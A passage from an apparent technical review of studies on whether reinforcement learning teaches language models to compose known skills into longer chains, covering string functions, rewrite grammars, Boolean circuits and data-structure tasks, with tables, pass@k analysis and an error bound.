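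*OMEGA* (2025) found the same weakness in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on separate skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but the models rarely solved problems that combined two of them. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happened because the training never rewarded combining skills. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) supports that reading. It removed a third of the functions from the reinforcement learning data and then restored them in different forms. Restoring them one at a time did little for deeper chains, while restoring them inside chains recovered much of the lost performance.

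Yuan and colleagues also ran several rounds of rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs. Accuracy reached only 15% on held-out pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on triples. They conclude that reinforcement learning itself is important, but the comparison doesn't show which part of it matters. Unlike rejection fine-tuning, reinforcement learning uses wrong responses as well as correct ones, and it draws new samples for every update instead of only between rounds.

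### Transfer to Countdown

Practicing pairs also helped with Countdown, the game of combining numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues also taught some models Countdown's basic skills in the first stage, but did all the reinforcement learning on strings.

| Model | Accuracy with three numbers |
|---|---|
| Basic skills for both tasks, no reinforcement learning | about 17% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on single string functions | about 20% |
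| The same, then reinforcement learning on single functions and pairs | 35% |

On Countdown problems with four numbers, the model that had practiced pairs of string functions solved about 6%, and the others solved almost none. A model with the same string practice but no Countdown training in the first stage failed completely.

Reinforcement learning on string problems made correct Countdown responses about twice as likely, even though it never sampled one. The model may have learned something general about chaining, or it may have learned to work longer and check more before it answers. The accuracy figures can't distinguish these explanations.

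### At which level the result leaves the base model's support

Yuan and colleagues also compared pass@k before and after reinforcement learning, up to k = 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the base model caught up as k grew, as in the benchmark studies by Yue and colleagues. On longer chains, the trained model's lead widened. With five functions, it grew from about 4 percentage points at k = 1 to about 25 at k = 1,024, a difference of about 64 of the 256 test problems.

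If the base model fails a problem in all 1,024 attempts, its chance of a correct response on any one attempt is probably below 0.3%. For many five-function problems, training therefore raised that chance from below a practical threshold to above it. This expanded threshold support at a budget of 1,024 samples, on problems longer than any in the training data.

Yuan and colleagues go further and call the widening gap "clear evidence of new skill acquisition". But a gap also widens when training only makes a rare success less rare. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct response to a problem from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. The trained model's pass@k lead is 0.1 points at k = 1 and 63 points at k = 1,024, then falls to 37 points at k = 100,000 and almost disappears at k = 1,000,000. Yuan and colleagues accept that "any reasonable model could theoretically achieve pass@∞ = 1", so the curves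 would have to meet eventually.

Someone who believes that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model can therefore reply that the full chain already had positive probability. Whether this answers Yuan and colleagues depends on what "support" means:

- **Exact support:** The reply is correct but has no force, because exact support excludes no finite response.
- **Threshold support for the correct mass:** The reply fails on many five-function problems at any threshold that 1,024 samples can test.
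- **Token-level threshold support:** The reply may well be correct, since the base model knew every function and sometimes linked them. Yuan and colleagues didn't measure next-token probabilities, so this remains a guess. Even if it is true, it places little limit on which problems the trained model can solve.

Yuan and colleagues define new skills as strategies that solve "previously unsolvable problems" by combining existing abilities. For a softmax model, "unsolvable" can only mean unsolved within a practical number of attempts. The two sides can then agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to call the result new.

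"Sharpening" also describes this experiment poorly. The base model's most common response to a triple was to ignore the nesting, so making its likely responses likelier, as power sampling does, would probably have lowered accuracy. Favoring the less common behavior required the reward. Training also never sampled a response to a five-function problem, so it can't have reweighted those responses directly. Their probability rose because practice on pairs changed parameters that longer chains also use, a possibility that the proof of Theorem C.1 omits.

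### An illustration: practicing short chains to solve long ones

The earlier example with five decisive steps, which uses invented numbers, also shows why it makes sense to start training on short chains. If the model has a 0.1 chance of completing each step and passing on the result, it solves a five-step problem once in 100,000 attempts and a two-step problem once in 100. With 16 attempts per problem, about 15% of two-step problems get at least one success, compared with 0.016% of five-step problems. Training therefore gets regular rewards on two-step problems and almost none on five-step problems.

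If training on pairs raises each step to 0.9, pairs succeed 81% of the time. Five-step chains then reach the 59% calculated earlier, but only if the gain carries over fully:

| Probability of each step in the long chain after training | Success on five steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (nothing carries over) | 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 0.24% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.9 (everything carries over) | 59% |

The string results fall in the middle. An accuracy of 64% on problems with two functions corresponds to 80% per function. If that rate held in longer chains, the model would solve 51% of problems with three functions, 41% with four and 33% with five. It solved about 27%, 15% and 5%.

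Even a small gain in per-step accuracy can be enough to start training on the long chains. At a success rate of 0.3 per step, about 4% of groups of 16 contain a correct five-step response, so the reward is no longer always zero. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found a similar effect on a graph-search task. With easier problems mixed into the training data, the model began to solve hard ones that had been out of the base model's reach.

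### When practice on long chains taught nothing

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a result that they describe as "in tension" with Yuan and colleagues' result. The problems in *Select and Improve* use arithmetic modulo 11, with made-up symbols in place of the numbers. In a chained problem, the answer to one part is used in the next. For example, one two-part problem, written in ordinary numbers, is to find x₁ such that 5 × x₁ = 5, which gives x₁ = 1, and then x₂ such that x₂ + x₁ = 1, which gives x₂ = 0.

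Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked solutions. One version of this data contained only unchained problems, and the other also included two-part chains. They then ran reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The model whose data included two-part chains improved substantially on these longer chains. The other model didn't improve at all, although it could solve the individual parts. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition but "does not learn composition from scratch".

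One obvious difference is the length of the chains in the reinforcement learning data. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues' shortest chains had three parts, some of which took two steps. In the illustration, moving from two steps to three makes success ten times rarer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also drew 8 responses per problem instead of 16 and sampled at temperature 0.7 instead of 1. If each step has one alternative, that temperature lowers the probability of the right option from 10% to about 4.2%, so a three-step chain succeeds about 7 times in 100,000 instead of once in 1,000.

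Training also used a KL penalty, with λ = 0.05, but this probably didn't cause the failure. At that setting, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct response by about 485 million, enough to raise its probability from 10⁻⁸ to 83%. The more likely obstacle is finding a first correct response to reinforce.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar contrast with chains of four string functions. Direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised training on chained examples reached 40% when the chains used all 21 functions and 48% when they used only those that preserve the string's length. Reinforcement learning then raised these figures to about 50% and 61%.

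### A test with two operations

But starting with pairs isn't always enough. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and to add 3 to the first digit, modulo 10. All three learned each operation almost perfectly. Qu then gave the models 0, 100 or 300 chained examples and ran reinforcement learning on chains of two to four operations that used both. The table shows pass@1 on held-out chains before and after reinforcement learning.

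| Chained examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 19.2% → 86.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

Without chained examples, none of the models solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each before reinforcement learning, yet Gemma improved with training and the Qwen models didn't. This may be because Gemma could already solve a few problems. According to the training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. Six successes in 128,000 attempts is a rate of about 5 in 100,000, and a model with that rate has about a 64% chance of no success in the 9,600 test attempts. Gemma could therefore score zero on the test even though its success rate was high enough for reinforcement learning to improve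 it.

Qu defines support by whether successes are common enough to find with a feasible number of samples. By this definition, Gemma's chains were just inside the support available to training, and the Qwen models' chains were outside it. Only checkpoints with some successes that sampling could feasibly find improved.

The experiment also qualifies the poor results of rejection fine-tuning. Supervised training alone, on 300 chained examples, raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 0% to 75.1%. But Qu's test chains used the same two operations as the examples, whereas Yuan and colleagues tested functions that had not appeared in any training pair. Supervised training may therefore teach particular chains more easily than chaining in general.

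### What counts as an atomic skill

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, agree with Yuan and colleagues but use "atomic" differently. They invented biographies and asked questions that require chaining several facts, such as what the business partner of a magazine's chief editor does for a living. Some facts were in the model's training data, and others appeared only in the prompt. The two atomic skills are answering from memory and answering from the prompt, and the composite task requires both in one question.

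The table shows accuracy on composite questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A path is the sequence of relations in a question, such as "chief editor, business partner, occupation".

| Training | Familiar paths | New paths, familiar relations | Paths with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on the two separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on composite questions | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |
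| Supervised on composite questions only | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Reinforcement learning roughly doubled accuracy in every group, and the trained model stayed well ahead up to k = 512. Models that had learned only one of the two skills improved much less. Supervised training on composite questions alone did best on familiar relations but poorly on new ones. However, supervised training on a mixture of all three kinds of question reached 43.3% on the new relations.

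In this experiment, however, the supervised questions for each separate skill already required chaining two to five facts, all from memory or all from the prompt. Reinforcement learning only had to teach the model to switch between sources within a chain. The model also answered between a quarter and a third of composite questions correctly before this training, so rewards were plentiful. In these respects, the design resembles the successful condition in *Select and Improve* more than it resembles the string experiment.

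The biography experiment shows that initial accuracy isn't all that matters. Models with a little supervised training on composite questions started at about the same accuracy as the model that had learned both skills separately, but gained almost nothing from the same reinforcement learning. The total probability a model gives to correct answers on the training questions determines how often it is rewarded, but not how much it learns from each reward or how well that learning generalizes.

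Cheng, Yin and colleagues call mastery of the separate skills a strict prerequisite, but Qu's results suggest that a model can use an operation within a chain without being able to perform it on request. Some of Qu's models learned one operation by itself but encountered the other only in 300 chained examples. They scored 0–1% on the second operation by itself, yet reinforcement learning raised their accuracy on chains from under 1% to between 17% and 40%.

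### Why the experiments disagree

The table sets the designs side by side.

| Experiment | Chains in the supervised stage | Chains in reinforcement learning | Did chaining improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None | 2 functions | Yes, including longer chains |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None | 3–5 parts | No |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | 2 parts | 3–5 parts | Yes |
| Qu | None | 2–4 operations | Only for Gemma |
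| Qu | 100 or 300 examples | 2–4 operations | Yes |
| Cheng, Yin and colleagues | 2–5 facts from one source | 2–5 facts from both sources | Yes |

Most of the pattern makes sense if reinforcement learning improves chaining only when the model samples some complete chains during training. Chained examples and shorter chains both make sampling a complete chain more likely. The table does not explain why Llama could solve some pairs with no chained examples when Qu's two Qwen models could not.

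Several differences could be responsible. Llama has 8 billion parameters, while the other models have under 2 billion. Its first training stage covered 25 functions and used responses it had generated itself. Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead trained for 20 passes on a small set of worked solutions in a fixed format, which may have taught their model to stop after one answer. Qu's checker was stricter, because it rejected any response with a wrong intermediate string. No experiment varied these factors one at a time.

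The first stage had no chained examples, but Llama's pretraining data almost certainly did, and probably a great many. Nested function calls are standard in the code such models train on, and the meaningless names hide what each function does but not how nesting works. The string experiment shows that reinforcement learning can turn a weak ability to chain functions into a much stronger one that works on new functions and longer problems. Testing whether reinforcement learning can create that ability from nothing requires models trained from scratch on known data.

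## Transformers trained from scratch on known data

Researchers who generate all of a model's pretraining data know which operations and chains of operations the model has seen, whereas with Llama or Qwen they have to guess. Two groups have trained small transformers on such data to test whether reinforcement learning can leave a base model's support, and their conclusions seem opposed. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, conclude that reinforcement learning builds new strategies out of familiar steps. An October 2025 study of GRPO, here called the reweighting study, concludes that reinforcement learning only sharpens what pretraining already favoured.

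When the training data are known, researchers can check whether a chain was in the training set. They still have to sample from the model to estimate the chain's probability, because models also generalize to sequences outside that set.

### A grammar of symbol rewrites

The grammar that Abdulsalam and colleagues use has 20 letters. Each letter can expand into any of one to three fixed strings, each two to six letters long. For example, s can become "bb" and q can become "imr". No two letters share a string, so each string contracts back to exactly one letter. Applying one rule once is a *primitive* step, the atomic skill in this experiment.

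The transformer learned from random chains of 5 to 50 primitive steps. Each step applied at most one rule to the word that the previous step produced, and the chains had no goal.

In the reinforcement learning stage, a program expands a letter several times, and the model has to get back to that letter from the resulting word. Starting from b, the program might produce sqjg, bbqjg, bbimrjg and finally bbimrgdg. One solution is:

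| Word before | Contraction | Word after |
|---|---|---|
| bbimrgdg | imr → q | bbqgdg |
| bbqgdg | gd → j | bbqjg |
| bbqjg | bb → s | sqjg |
| sqjg | sqjg → b | b |

A response gets a reward of 1 if it has the right format and ends with the right letter, whether or not the rewrites in between obey the grammar.

Responses can have at most 256 tokens, so some problems can't be solved one rule at a time and the model has to save steps. In the example, it could merge the last two contractions into a single rewrite, bbqjg → b, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a *macro*. It could also contract two neighbouring strings at once, imrgd → qj, which they call a *parallel* contraction. The pretraining data contain neither kind of rewrite. A rewrite that doesn't follow from any combination of rules is called *spurious*.

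### Problems that the pretrained model rarely solves

Abdulsalam and colleagues gave the pretrained model 80 new problems over the token limit, in five groups of 16. The groups seem to run from one contraction over the limit to five, and training covered only problems up to two contractions over. The table shows how many problems the model solved at least once.

| Samples per problem | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
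|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems in groups 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The base model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of those 32 problems. For any one problem, this only puts its correct mass below about 0.3%, but the 32,768 failures together put the average below about one in 11,000. A model that solves a problem half the time in 16 attempts has a correct mass of about 4% on that problem, more than 400 times the limit on the average. Reinforcement learning therefore expanded threshold support, measured on the correct mass.

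By the definition of difficulty, no response that applies one rule per step can solve these problems within 256 tokens. The base model still had a few successes, solving 10 of the 16 problems in group 1. It must therefore have taken shortcuts of some kind before reinforcement learning began, using rewrites, valid or spurious, that its training data never contained.

### What the audit of every rewrite found

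Because the rules are known, a program can classify each rewrite in each response. Early in training, successful responses consisted mostly of primitive contractions. Macros started to become more common around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered primitive contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions came later. The model found new macros fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, most of the macros it wrote had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was mostly reusing shortcuts rather than relying on luck to find a new one for each problem.

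Rejection fine-tuning on the same prompts improved faster at first and then levelled off. Reinforcement learning kept improving, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems. The fine-tuned model wrote many non-primitive rewrites, but a large share of them were spurious.

Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with a formula for GRPO. Suppose n of the G responses to a prompt are correct, and a certain rewrite appears in k⁺ of the correct responses and k⁻ of the wrong ones. Ignoring token-level details, the push on that rewrite is proportional to

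√(n(G − n)) × ( k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n) )

Each group had four responses. If two are correct, and a spurious rewrite appears in one correct response and both wrong ones, the push on the rewrite is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, so it becomes less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong responses, so the model still learns the rewrite from the correct one.

In the ideal case of unlimited samples and tiny updates, both methods move the model in the same direction, as Abdulsalam and colleagues also show. The gap must then come from small groups and repeated updates, and the formula plausibly explains how. A gap also appears outside this grammar. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared the two methods on a counting task with Qwen3-4B-Base, and GRPO led by 10.9 points. Three rounds of rejection fine-tuning recovered only 3.2 of those points.

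### Which pretraining made the shortcuts possible

In the most useful experiment in the grammar study, Abdulsalam and colleagues changed the pretraining data by varying a weight that favours contractions over expansions. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, the unweighted generator picks the contraction 25% of the time, and a weight of 4 raises this to 57%. Higher weights also produce longer runs of contractions.

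With a low weight, reinforcement learning never reliably reached macros or parallel contractions. To get there, the model needed to have seen contractions following one another, not just more contractions. In a control, the data had about as many contractions as with a weight of 2, but fewer in a row, and the model behaved much like the unweighted one.

The base model had already seen long chains, so the experiment isn't evidence that chaining can arise from nothing. Reinforcement learning added the ability to aim the chains at a target and compress them.

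Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test on Boolean circuits with Qwen3-4B, whose pretraining they did not control. They first used supervised training to teach the model to eliminate one gate at a time, with meaningless tokens in place of the gates' names. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer, under a limit of 128 tokens.

| Shortcut | Did the training problems require it? | Correct uses on new circuits |
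|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The supervised examples contained none of these shortcuts. The first three remove a part of the circuit that is always true or always false, and the model extended that idea to a case it hadn't needed in training. It never found the last one, which works differently. Every successful solution used only valid steps, so on this task the model wasn't exploiting the fact that the reward didn't depend on the steps.

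### The argument that GRPO only reweights

The reweighting study first derives the odds formula given in the KL section, which implies that a correct mass c of exactly zero stays zero. A softmax model never meets that condition, which the exact-zero proof in *The Invisible Leash* also requires.

The gain in accuracy is at most (e^(1/λ) − 1) × c, so it shrinks toward zero as c does. The gain grows with c until c reaches 1/(e^(1/(2λ)) + 1), then falls because there is less room left to improve.

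The study also applies the formula to responses made of many uncertain tokens. If a problem's only correct response has ten tokens, each with probability 0.01, the correct mass is 10⁻²⁰. The best policy raises it to at least one half only if λ is about 0.022 or lower.

This analysis concerns the correct mass of whole responses, for a policy that has reached the optimum separately on each prompt. It is a poor guide to the study's own experiments. Most of those experiments used λ = 0.005, which multiplies the odds of a correct response by about 10⁸⁷. At that setting, the optimal policy answers correctly more than 99% of the time wherever c is above 10⁻⁸⁴, and the gain stops growing with c at around 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A model near this optimum would solve practically every problem, so the penalty doesn't explain the trained models' failures, and those failures don't support the theorem.

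### Depth, length, new tokens and composition

The transformers in the study had about 45 million parameters and were trained on two string operations. *Shift* moves the first character of a string to the end, and *traversal* replaces each character with the one it leads to in a fixed graph. For example, shifting ANANE gives NANEA, and traversing NANEA gives OFOOF.

The researchers either left one kind of problem out of the pretraining data or included it in a chosen proportion. They then used supervised training on the familiar problems, followed by 60 steps of GRPO on either familiar or unfamiliar problems. The table shows accuracy on the unfamiliar kind.

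| Familiar problems | Unfamiliar problems | After GRPO, with none in pretraining | Reported gain with some in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 steps | 3 steps | 0% | 8 to 39 points |
| 2 and 3 steps | 1 step | about 6% | up to 36 points |
| 5 and 6 characters | 7 characters | 0% | up to 21 points |
| One set of tokens | Same task, new tokens | 0% | up to 30 points |
| Either operation twice | Shift, then traversal | 0% | up to 6 points |
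| Either operation twice | Traversal, then shift | 0% | up to 10 points |

GRPO's gains on composition were small because the model already got 75% right beforehand, even with only 2.5% of the pretraining data combining the two operations.

The study concludes that GRPO brings no improvement on a task missing from pretraining, but its one-step test is an exception. The base model saw no one-step problems in pretraining and scored 0% on them, yet GRPO on one-step problems raised accuracy by about 6 points. The researchers explain that a single step is already part of every longer solution. That explanation is fair, but it implies that a model scoring 0% on a task can still have learned something in pretraining that GRPO can build on.

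Exposure isn't always enough either. In the reverse of the length test, models had to handle five-character strings after learning mostly longer ones. They often got every character right but then wrote two padding symbols instead of three, a single nearly certain wrong token that made the whole response wrong. The error persisted even when five-character strings made up a third of the pretraining data, and GRPO didn't fix it.

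The model failed the test with new tokens for a different reason. It had never seen where those tokens lead in the graph, so it lacked the atomic skill and could only guess. If there were 30 tokens to choose from, a six-character guess would be right once in 729 million attempts. Neither side of the debate expects a final-answer reward to work at those odds.

### What a score of 0% means here

The reweighting study measured accuracy at a temperature of 0.1 and a top-p of 0.8, which almost always picks the most likely token. At these settings, the sampler never picks a token with probability 0.4 if its only alternative has probability 0.6.

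Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, show that such a score can be misleading. They trained transformers from scratch to multiply 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples worked through the product one number at a time, and the rest gave only the answer. Even after more than ten million examples, the model was right half the time, the same as chance, when it always took the most likely token. With ordinary sampling, it wrote the long solution correctly about a quarter of the time. A brief round of reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100%.

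The decisive choice comes after the first symbol, where the model either stops or continues. Long solutions make up 25% of its responses, and short guesses that begin with the same symbol make up another 37.5%. The model therefore continues with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375), or 40%. Near-greedy sampling misses the option to continue despite that probability.

This doesn't prove that the reweighting study's models had hidden abilities. For the new tokens, results hardly changed at temperatures up to 0.9. But for three-step problems and for composition, a score of 0% under near-greedy sampling before training doesn't show whether the total probability of correct responses was 10⁻² or 10⁻²⁰.

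GRPO's failure narrows this range only a little. Sixty steps with 64 prompts each and 8 samples per prompt would produce about 31,000 responses, or fewer if the batch size of 64 counts responses rather than prompts. With a correct mass of 10⁻⁵, a run of 31,000 responses would have a 73% chance of containing no correct response.

### Do the two studies disagree?

Both sets of measurements on composition indicate that reinforcement learning needs some chaining to start from. The reweighting study's models had never seen the two operations in one chain, and they learned nothing from GRPO. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained their models on many chains, and when they reduced the chaining in pretraining, the shortcuts mostly did not appear.

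Much of the remaining disagreement is over the word "new". Abdulsalam and colleagues compare the trained model's rewrites with the pretraining data, so a macro counts as new because the data contain no macros. The reweighting study compares the trained model with the base model's probabilities, so a macro that the base model could write once in a thousand attempts isn't new. The same rewrite can therefore be new by only one of the two tests. The audit works on single rewrites, a level between the token and the whole response, and neither test covers next tokens.

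The designs also differ in ways that would push the results apart even if the models were equally capable.

| | Rewrite grammar | Reweighting study |
|---|---|---|
| Chains in pretraining | 5–50 steps, all rules mixed | 1–3 steps, or one operation repeated |
| Reinforcement learning problems | Easy and hard together | Only familiar or only unfamiliar |
| What counts as correct | Any well-formed route to the target letter | One exact string |
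| Length of training | Over 12,500 iterations | 60 steps |
| Samples per prompt | 4 | 8 |
| Test | 16 attempts, against up to 1,024 for the base model | Near-greedy accuracy |

The most striking difference is the length of training. Macros only began to rise around iteration 5,000. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because batch sizes and learning rates differ, but a grammar run that stopped after 60 iterations would very probably have shown no macros.

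The choice of problems also matters, because GRPO needs groups that mix right and wrong responses. In the new-token test, the reweighting study's models already solved 98% of familiar problems, and at that rate only about 15% of groups of eight contain a failure. They solved almost none of the unfamiliar problems, so neither set offered much to learn from. In the grammar, 60% of the training problems fitted within the token limit, so the model earned rewards from the start, and what it learned on them carried over to harder problems. Bansal and colleagues similarly found in their experiments that the base model's pass@k was a good indicator of whether reinforcement learning would work.

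The reward also makes success in the grammar more likely because it accepts more than one response. Contractions can often happen in several orders, each a separate correct response, and the reward also accepts responses with spurious steps. A reward for an exact string accepts only one response.

One factual disagreement is whether GRPO can extend a model to chains deeper than those in pretraining. The reweighting study reports that it does not, while *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that it can. That study trained 100-million-parameter transformers from scratch on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, and counted a solution only if every step was right. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128, provided the problems were hard for the base model but not out of reach. Like the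 reweighting study, it also found that some minimum pretraining exposure was needed for unfamiliar settings, such as schools instead of zoos. Reinforcement learning couldn't carry a skill into a setting that was nearly absent from pretraining, but an exposure of about 1% was enough.

The results on depth probably differ because the jumps differ in size. Going from 10 operations to 11 lengthens the chain by 10%, while going from two steps to three lengthens it by 50%. Training on nine different lengths also gives a model more evidence that length can vary than training on only two. No experiment has yet changed the number of lengths in pretraining while holding everything else fixed.

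## Data-structure tasks: known operations in unfamiliar states

The probability of a whole response depends on how likely each step is after the prefix that the earlier steps produced. In experiments on composition, researchers often test each operation alone and then ask why a chain of them fails, but a step's probability after that prefix can differ widely from its probability when the model is prompted for it alone. A step can be inside the base model's token-level threshold support after one prefix and outside it after another.

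Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns common words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns.

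The researchers then edited the earlier answers in the conversation. When all of them were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below accuracy at the first turn, and it fell further as more wrong answers were inserted. A response without mistakes always has a correct history, so only the decline that occurs with a correct history lowers its probability. Part of that decline may come from the totals, which tend to grow from two digits to three. Wrong answers in the history make it harder to recover from a mistake, but models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected by them.

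Testing operations in isolation can also underrate a model, as it did with Qu's models that used an operation inside chains but failed when asked for it directly. Qu proposes a complementary measurement: give the model the first t steps of a verified solution and record how often it finishes correctly. If only one route leads to the answer, dividing the rate at one point by the rate at the next gives the probability that the model takes the step between them correctly. For example, a model that finishes 20% of the time from one point and 80% of the time from the next takes that step correctly 25% of the time.

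### Chains, mixtures and branches

A September 2026 study of reinforcement learning, here called the data-structure study, asks whether practice on single operations prepares a model for sequences of them. It draws on *DSR-Bench*, a benchmark with 35 operations on 20 data structures. The main tasks use insertion and deletion in arrays, binary search trees, heaps, hashmaps and counting Bloom filters, which use counters to keep an approximate record of what a set contains. A program computes every correct answer, and the tasks come in three types:

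- **One operation repeated**, such as a series of insertions into a list.
- **Mixed operations**, such as insertions and deletions in the same tree.
- **Branches that merge**, where the model works out several results separately and then combines them.

The following mixed task uses a binary search tree, in which smaller values go to the left of a node and larger ones to the right. The table lists each tree from its root, with the left branch before the right.

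| Operation | Tree afterwards |
|---|---|
| Insert 5 | 5 |
| Insert 2 | 5, 2 |
| Insert 8 | 5, 2, 8 |
| Delete 2 | 5, 8 |
| Insert 3 | 5, 3, 8 |

A single-operation prompt could show the tree 5, 2, 8 and ask the model to delete 2. The fourth step above is the same operation on the same tree, but the model has to build the tree first and continue afterwards.

For the third type, the model builds a *segment tree*, which repeatedly splits a list in half and stores four numbers for each piece: its sum, the largest sum of a run starting at its left end, the largest sum of a run ending at its right end, and the largest sum of any run. For example, the model splits the list 4, −1 into two single numbers, summarizes them as (4, 4, 4, 4) and (−1, −1, −1, −1), and merges the summaries into (3, 4, 3, 4). It can summarize either number first, but it must summarize both before merging.

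### Sequences teach single operations better than the reverse

The researchers trained instruction-tuned models, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with GRPO on either single operations or whole sequences of operations. The reward depended only on the final answer. They trained on lengths 5 to 10 and tested on lengths up to 30. Length is the initial number of elements and, for sequences, also the number of operations. Each run had 30 updates, with five responses to each of 128 prompts per update, for 19,200 responses in total.

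Training on single operations did not reliably improve performance on sequences. Tasks became harder as they switched between operations more often, and the performance of models trained on single operations collapsed on tasks with merging branches. Training on sequences transferred much better to single operations. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also found that difficulty under reinforcement learning in the number game Countdown depended on both the number of steps and how they fit together.

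*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* reports a similar comparison using the string functions from Yuan and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first received supervised training on chains of three functions, then 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or chains of three. The test used new chains of four.

| Reinforcement learning data | Accuracy on new chains of four |
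|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Single functions | 14.8% |
| Chains of three | 42.6% |

Practice on single functions helped somewhat with chains, perhaps because this model had already seen chains in supervised training. Transfer from chains to single functions was strong. After reinforcement learning on only chains of three, a model scored 43.7 percentage points higher on single functions than before.

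The data-structure study found the same asymmetry in a small test of tool use. One model was trained on 300 requests that each needed one function call, and another on 300 that each needed several. The model trained on single-call requests did poorly on those that needed several calls, while the other did well on both kinds.

However, training on sequences of operations did not teach the model operations it lacked. Training on ordinary search trees brought only small gains on two-dimensional trees, which require a new splitting operation, while training directly on two-dimensional trees helped much more. Gains were also modest when the researchers described the search tree as a clinic's appointment book.

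### How small errors on single operations become failed sequences

The data-structure study explains the asymmetry with a bound on how often sequences fail. The bound depends on the *decision context*, which is the set of operations that could correctly come next, together with their inputs. In the search-tree example, the context at step four contains only the deletion of 2 from the tree 5, 2, 8.

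Let a(c) be the share of single-operation training examples with context c, and e(c) the trained model's chance of a mistake there. The average error on single operations is then ε₁ = Σ_c a(c)e(c). Let μ_t(c) be the chance that a sequence has context c at step t, given no mistakes so far. For sequences of T steps, the *coverage factor* is

C_T = max_c [ Σ_t μ_t(c) / a(c) ]

(The study writes C_T(q), with q for the training distribution; the letter a avoids a clash with the base model.) The bound says that

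P(the sequence fails) ≤ C_T × ε₁

The proof takes three steps:

1. A wrong final answer requires a first mistake somewhere, so the chance of failure is at most the sum, over all steps, of the chance of a mistake at that step after a correct start.
2. The chance of a mistake at step t is the average of e(c) over the contexts at that step, Σ_c μ_t(c)e(c).
3. Multiplying and dividing by a(c) turns the total into a sum of a(c)e(c), with each term weighted by the ratio inside C_T. Replacing every ratio with the largest one gives the bound.

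C_T, the largest ratio of a context's expected visits to its share of the training data, is at least T because the expected visits add up to T and the shares add up to 1. When the training data match the sequences perfectly, a 1% error on single operations allows at most 5% failures over five steps. If every sequence passes through a context that makes up only 0.1% of the training data, C_T is at least 1,000, and the bound for the same 1% error exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit the failure rate.

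The study proves that this worst case can happen. For example, a task might be to insert the numbers 1 to 30, in order, into an empty list, with all 30 insertions equally common in training. A model that always gets the last insertion wrong is right on 96.7% of single operations but fails every sequence. If it had the same overall error rate but was equally likely to fail at each step, independently of the others, it would complete 36% of sequences. *LEAD* (2026) describes this kind of failure in long reasoning tasks, where one step that a model consistently gets wrong makes success practically impossible, even with majority voting and high competence on all the other steps.

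A large C_T doesn't itself cause failure, because the inequality only bounds the worst case. A model that has learned a general rule for insertion may handle contexts it rarely or never practised. The study scores only final answers, partly because requiring intermediate results lowered accuracy, so it doesn't directly test whether the models fail in the poorly covered contexts.

The bound also assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the decision context, so deleting 2 from the same tree would be as error-prone in a short prompt as after 20 operations. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the guarantee optimistic. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell over a long conversation even when its history contained no mistakes, which gives reason to doubt the assumption.

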